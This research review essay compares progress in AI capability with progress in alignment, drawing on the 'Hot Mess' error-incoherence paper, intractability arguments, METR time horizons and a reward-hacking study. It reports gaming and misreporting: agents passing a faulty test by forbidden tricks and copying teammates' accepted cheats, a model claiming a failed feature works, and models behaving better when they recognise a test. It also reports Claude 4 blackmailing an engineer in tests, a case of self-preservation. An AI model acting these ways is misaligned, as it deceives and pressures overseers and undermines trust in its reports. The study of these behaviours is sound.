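Developers may be able to improve the feedback. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Greenblatt said that basic scalable oversight methods, which use AI to help people supervise AI, have worked better than expected, though researchers have put less effort into them than Greenblatt had hoped. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment needs many rounds of experiments and ways to turn more computing power into better honesty and monitoring, rather than one clever idea.

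### *The Hot Mess of AI*

Competence can also look like a tiny target if it means steering steadily towards a goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) describe a language model as a dynamical system, one whose state changes step by step according to a rule. They write that the systems that optimise a fixed goal have "measure zero" among all such systems. This means a random draw has no chance of producing one, just as a perfectly sharp dart has no chance of landing exactly on a line of no width. They conclude that nobody should expect AIs to act as optimisers without considerable effort, or expect training them to do so to be easier than training other properties into them.

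How rare optimisers are depends on the definition. Suppose a system's state is a list of n numbers and its goal is to bring them all to zero. An n × n table of random numbers, drawn from a bell curve, determines the direction of the next small move from each state. The chance that the system always heads straight for its goal is zero. If each move only has to bring the system closer to its goal, whatever its state, the chance is 15% for two numbers, 2.5% for three and less than one in a trillion for ten. Systems that meet this looser definition are still very rare in many dimensions, but a search could find one with enough bits of selection.

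Hägele and colleagues' experiments address a different question, which is whether models fail consistently or at random. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

If the right answer is 0 and a model answers 5, 1, 5 and 1 on four runs, its average answer is 3, so the squared bias is 9. Each answer is 2 away from the average, so the variance is 4. Variance makes up 4/13, or 31%, of the total error. Hägele and colleagues call this share "error-incoherence". A model that pursued the same wrong goal in the same way every time would have an error-incoherence close to zero.

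Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about safety, among other tasks. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

The effect of model size was more mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to become less consistent, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that minimizes a simple bowl-shaped loss by moving downhill. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. This is the opposite of Rogero's prediction,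 but here the objective was simple and every training example showed it.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still worry about AIs consistently pursuing badly chosen goals that developers did train them to pursue.

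In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that nearly every interesting property, including the ability to write grammatical English, has measure zero among dynamical systems. Developers don't pick systems at random, and they are working hard to build AIs that can pursue difficult goals for a long time. RobertM also points out that a nearly perfect model could score as highly incoherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of a millionth would have hardly any error, but almost all of that error would be variance.

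One of the researchers agreed that almost all useful properties are rare, and said that this was the point, because developers have to work for each one. The researcher argued that companies reduce the total error without controlling how it divides into bias and variance. The group also revised its blog post to clarify that it had measured only the make-up of errors. Another critic suggested that long chains of reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than short ones. If so, the link with reasoning length could come from the questions and not from the models.

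Neither the "measure zero" argument nor a count of possible goals shows what training favours. The experiments are better evidence, but they cover tasks with a known right answer, so they can't show whether a model has a consistent hidden goal.

### An argument that learning competence is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues made the argument Gyges criticised, that learning from data can't produce human-like intelligence. They put the number of possible situations in a short conversation at 10²⁷⁰, which is about the number of different strings of 900 binary digits, so no data set could cover more than a tiny fraction of those situations.

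The formal part of their argument concerns an engineer who can sample human behaviour freely and must find a program of limited length that behaves acceptably at least slightly more often than chance. The proof shows that a fast method for doing this could also distinguish data that some short program fits perfectly from data that no short program predicts better than chance. Computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no fast method can always do that.

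In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof treats human behaviour as if it could follow any pattern, but human behaviour has particular regularities, and a learning method's inductive bias may suit them. The no free lunch theorem has the same limitation when people apply it to real problems.

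Models have since done well at the kind of task in the example. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a human character, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Five minutes of chat is a small part of human behaviour, but 73% is far more than a slight improvement on chance.

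### Do values come with human text?

If human behaviour is regular enough to learn, human values may be too, since they shape much of that behaviour. Optimists argue that a model learns much of both from pretraining on human writing. Emergent misalignment gives this view some support, because it suggests that models link different kinds of good and bad behaviour.

Yudkowsky and Soares call that result a positive but minor update in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It suggests that relatively weak AIs may be more useful than they had expected. But they doubt that the direction for "goodness" inside a model is real goodness, and the difference would matter if a superintelligence pursued that direction as hard as it could.

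*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* takes a middle position. Its writer has become less worried over the past five years, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. The writer compares alignment with past engineering projects by the years of work they took, and guesses that it is harder than steam engines and probably easier than the Apollo programme. The writer also guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done, and doesn't expect it to be finished before superintelligence arrives at the present rate of progress.

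Others draw the opposite lesson from using the models. In the discussion of *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil*, one reader describes a model that spends more than five minutes trying to build a feature, fails, and reports that everything works. The reader thinks alignment now looks at least as hard as a year earlier.

### Measured progress

Capability has a fairly intuitive scale. The evaluation organisation METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that a model completes half of the time. Its estimate was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025 and about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, roughly 17 times as long. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 6 to 98 hours, because the model could do nearly all of the test tasks.

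Some alignment scores also improved quickly. Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer in Anthropic's tests, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero. But Greenblatt writes in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behave much worse in practice than you would expect from their system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with new models. He thinks part of the gap comes from using the models in unusual ways.

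A study of cheating shows how much such scores can depend on the setting. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade the tricks that would pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid varied what agents saw of their teammates' work.

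In one experiment, agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In another, they worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The table shows how the cheating rate in a later experiment varied with the number of accepted cheats in the record.

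| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The wording of the instructions also affected cheating. When the record was empty, 4 of 68 agents cheated, but this rose to 30 of 68 when the instructions included a sentence to the effect that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Catching cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

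Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and also shows agents a method that works. The effect of the label supports the first explanation, and the copying of rejected cheats supports the second.

Cheating carried over to a new problem in the same conversation. There, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked "accepted", 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating considerably, though most agents still cheated if the record already contained an accepted cheat.

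Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So competence does not make cheating unavoidable. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

### Why the two scales are hard to compare

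One correct proof is enough to show that a model can prove a theorem, but no single answer can show that it is honest. Even after 84 runs without cheating, the true cheating rate could be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million such runs. The test conditions would also have to match real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

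Progress in competence can also hide progress in values. If a model breaks a rule in 1% of its actions, it has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in a task of 100 actions. If its successor breaks the rule in 0.1% of its actions but takes on tasks of 1,000 actions, the chance per task is still 63%, even though the rate per action has fallen tenfold. A low cheating rate may also mean that a model isn't skilled enough to cheat, in which case a more capable model with the same motives would look worse.

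People also disagree about what an alignment score should measure. In the discussion of *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment*, Greenblatt proposes a target well short of full human values, namely AIs that reliably pursue the intended aims when people hand safety research over to them. He thinks it reasonably likely that AIs capable of this work won't scheme, even without a major advance. Rogero answers that nobody can engineer specific goals into weak AIs either, and counts an AI as aligned only if its main goal is to work out what people value and act on it. By that standard, less cheating counts as progress only if it reflects a change in the model's ultimate goals.
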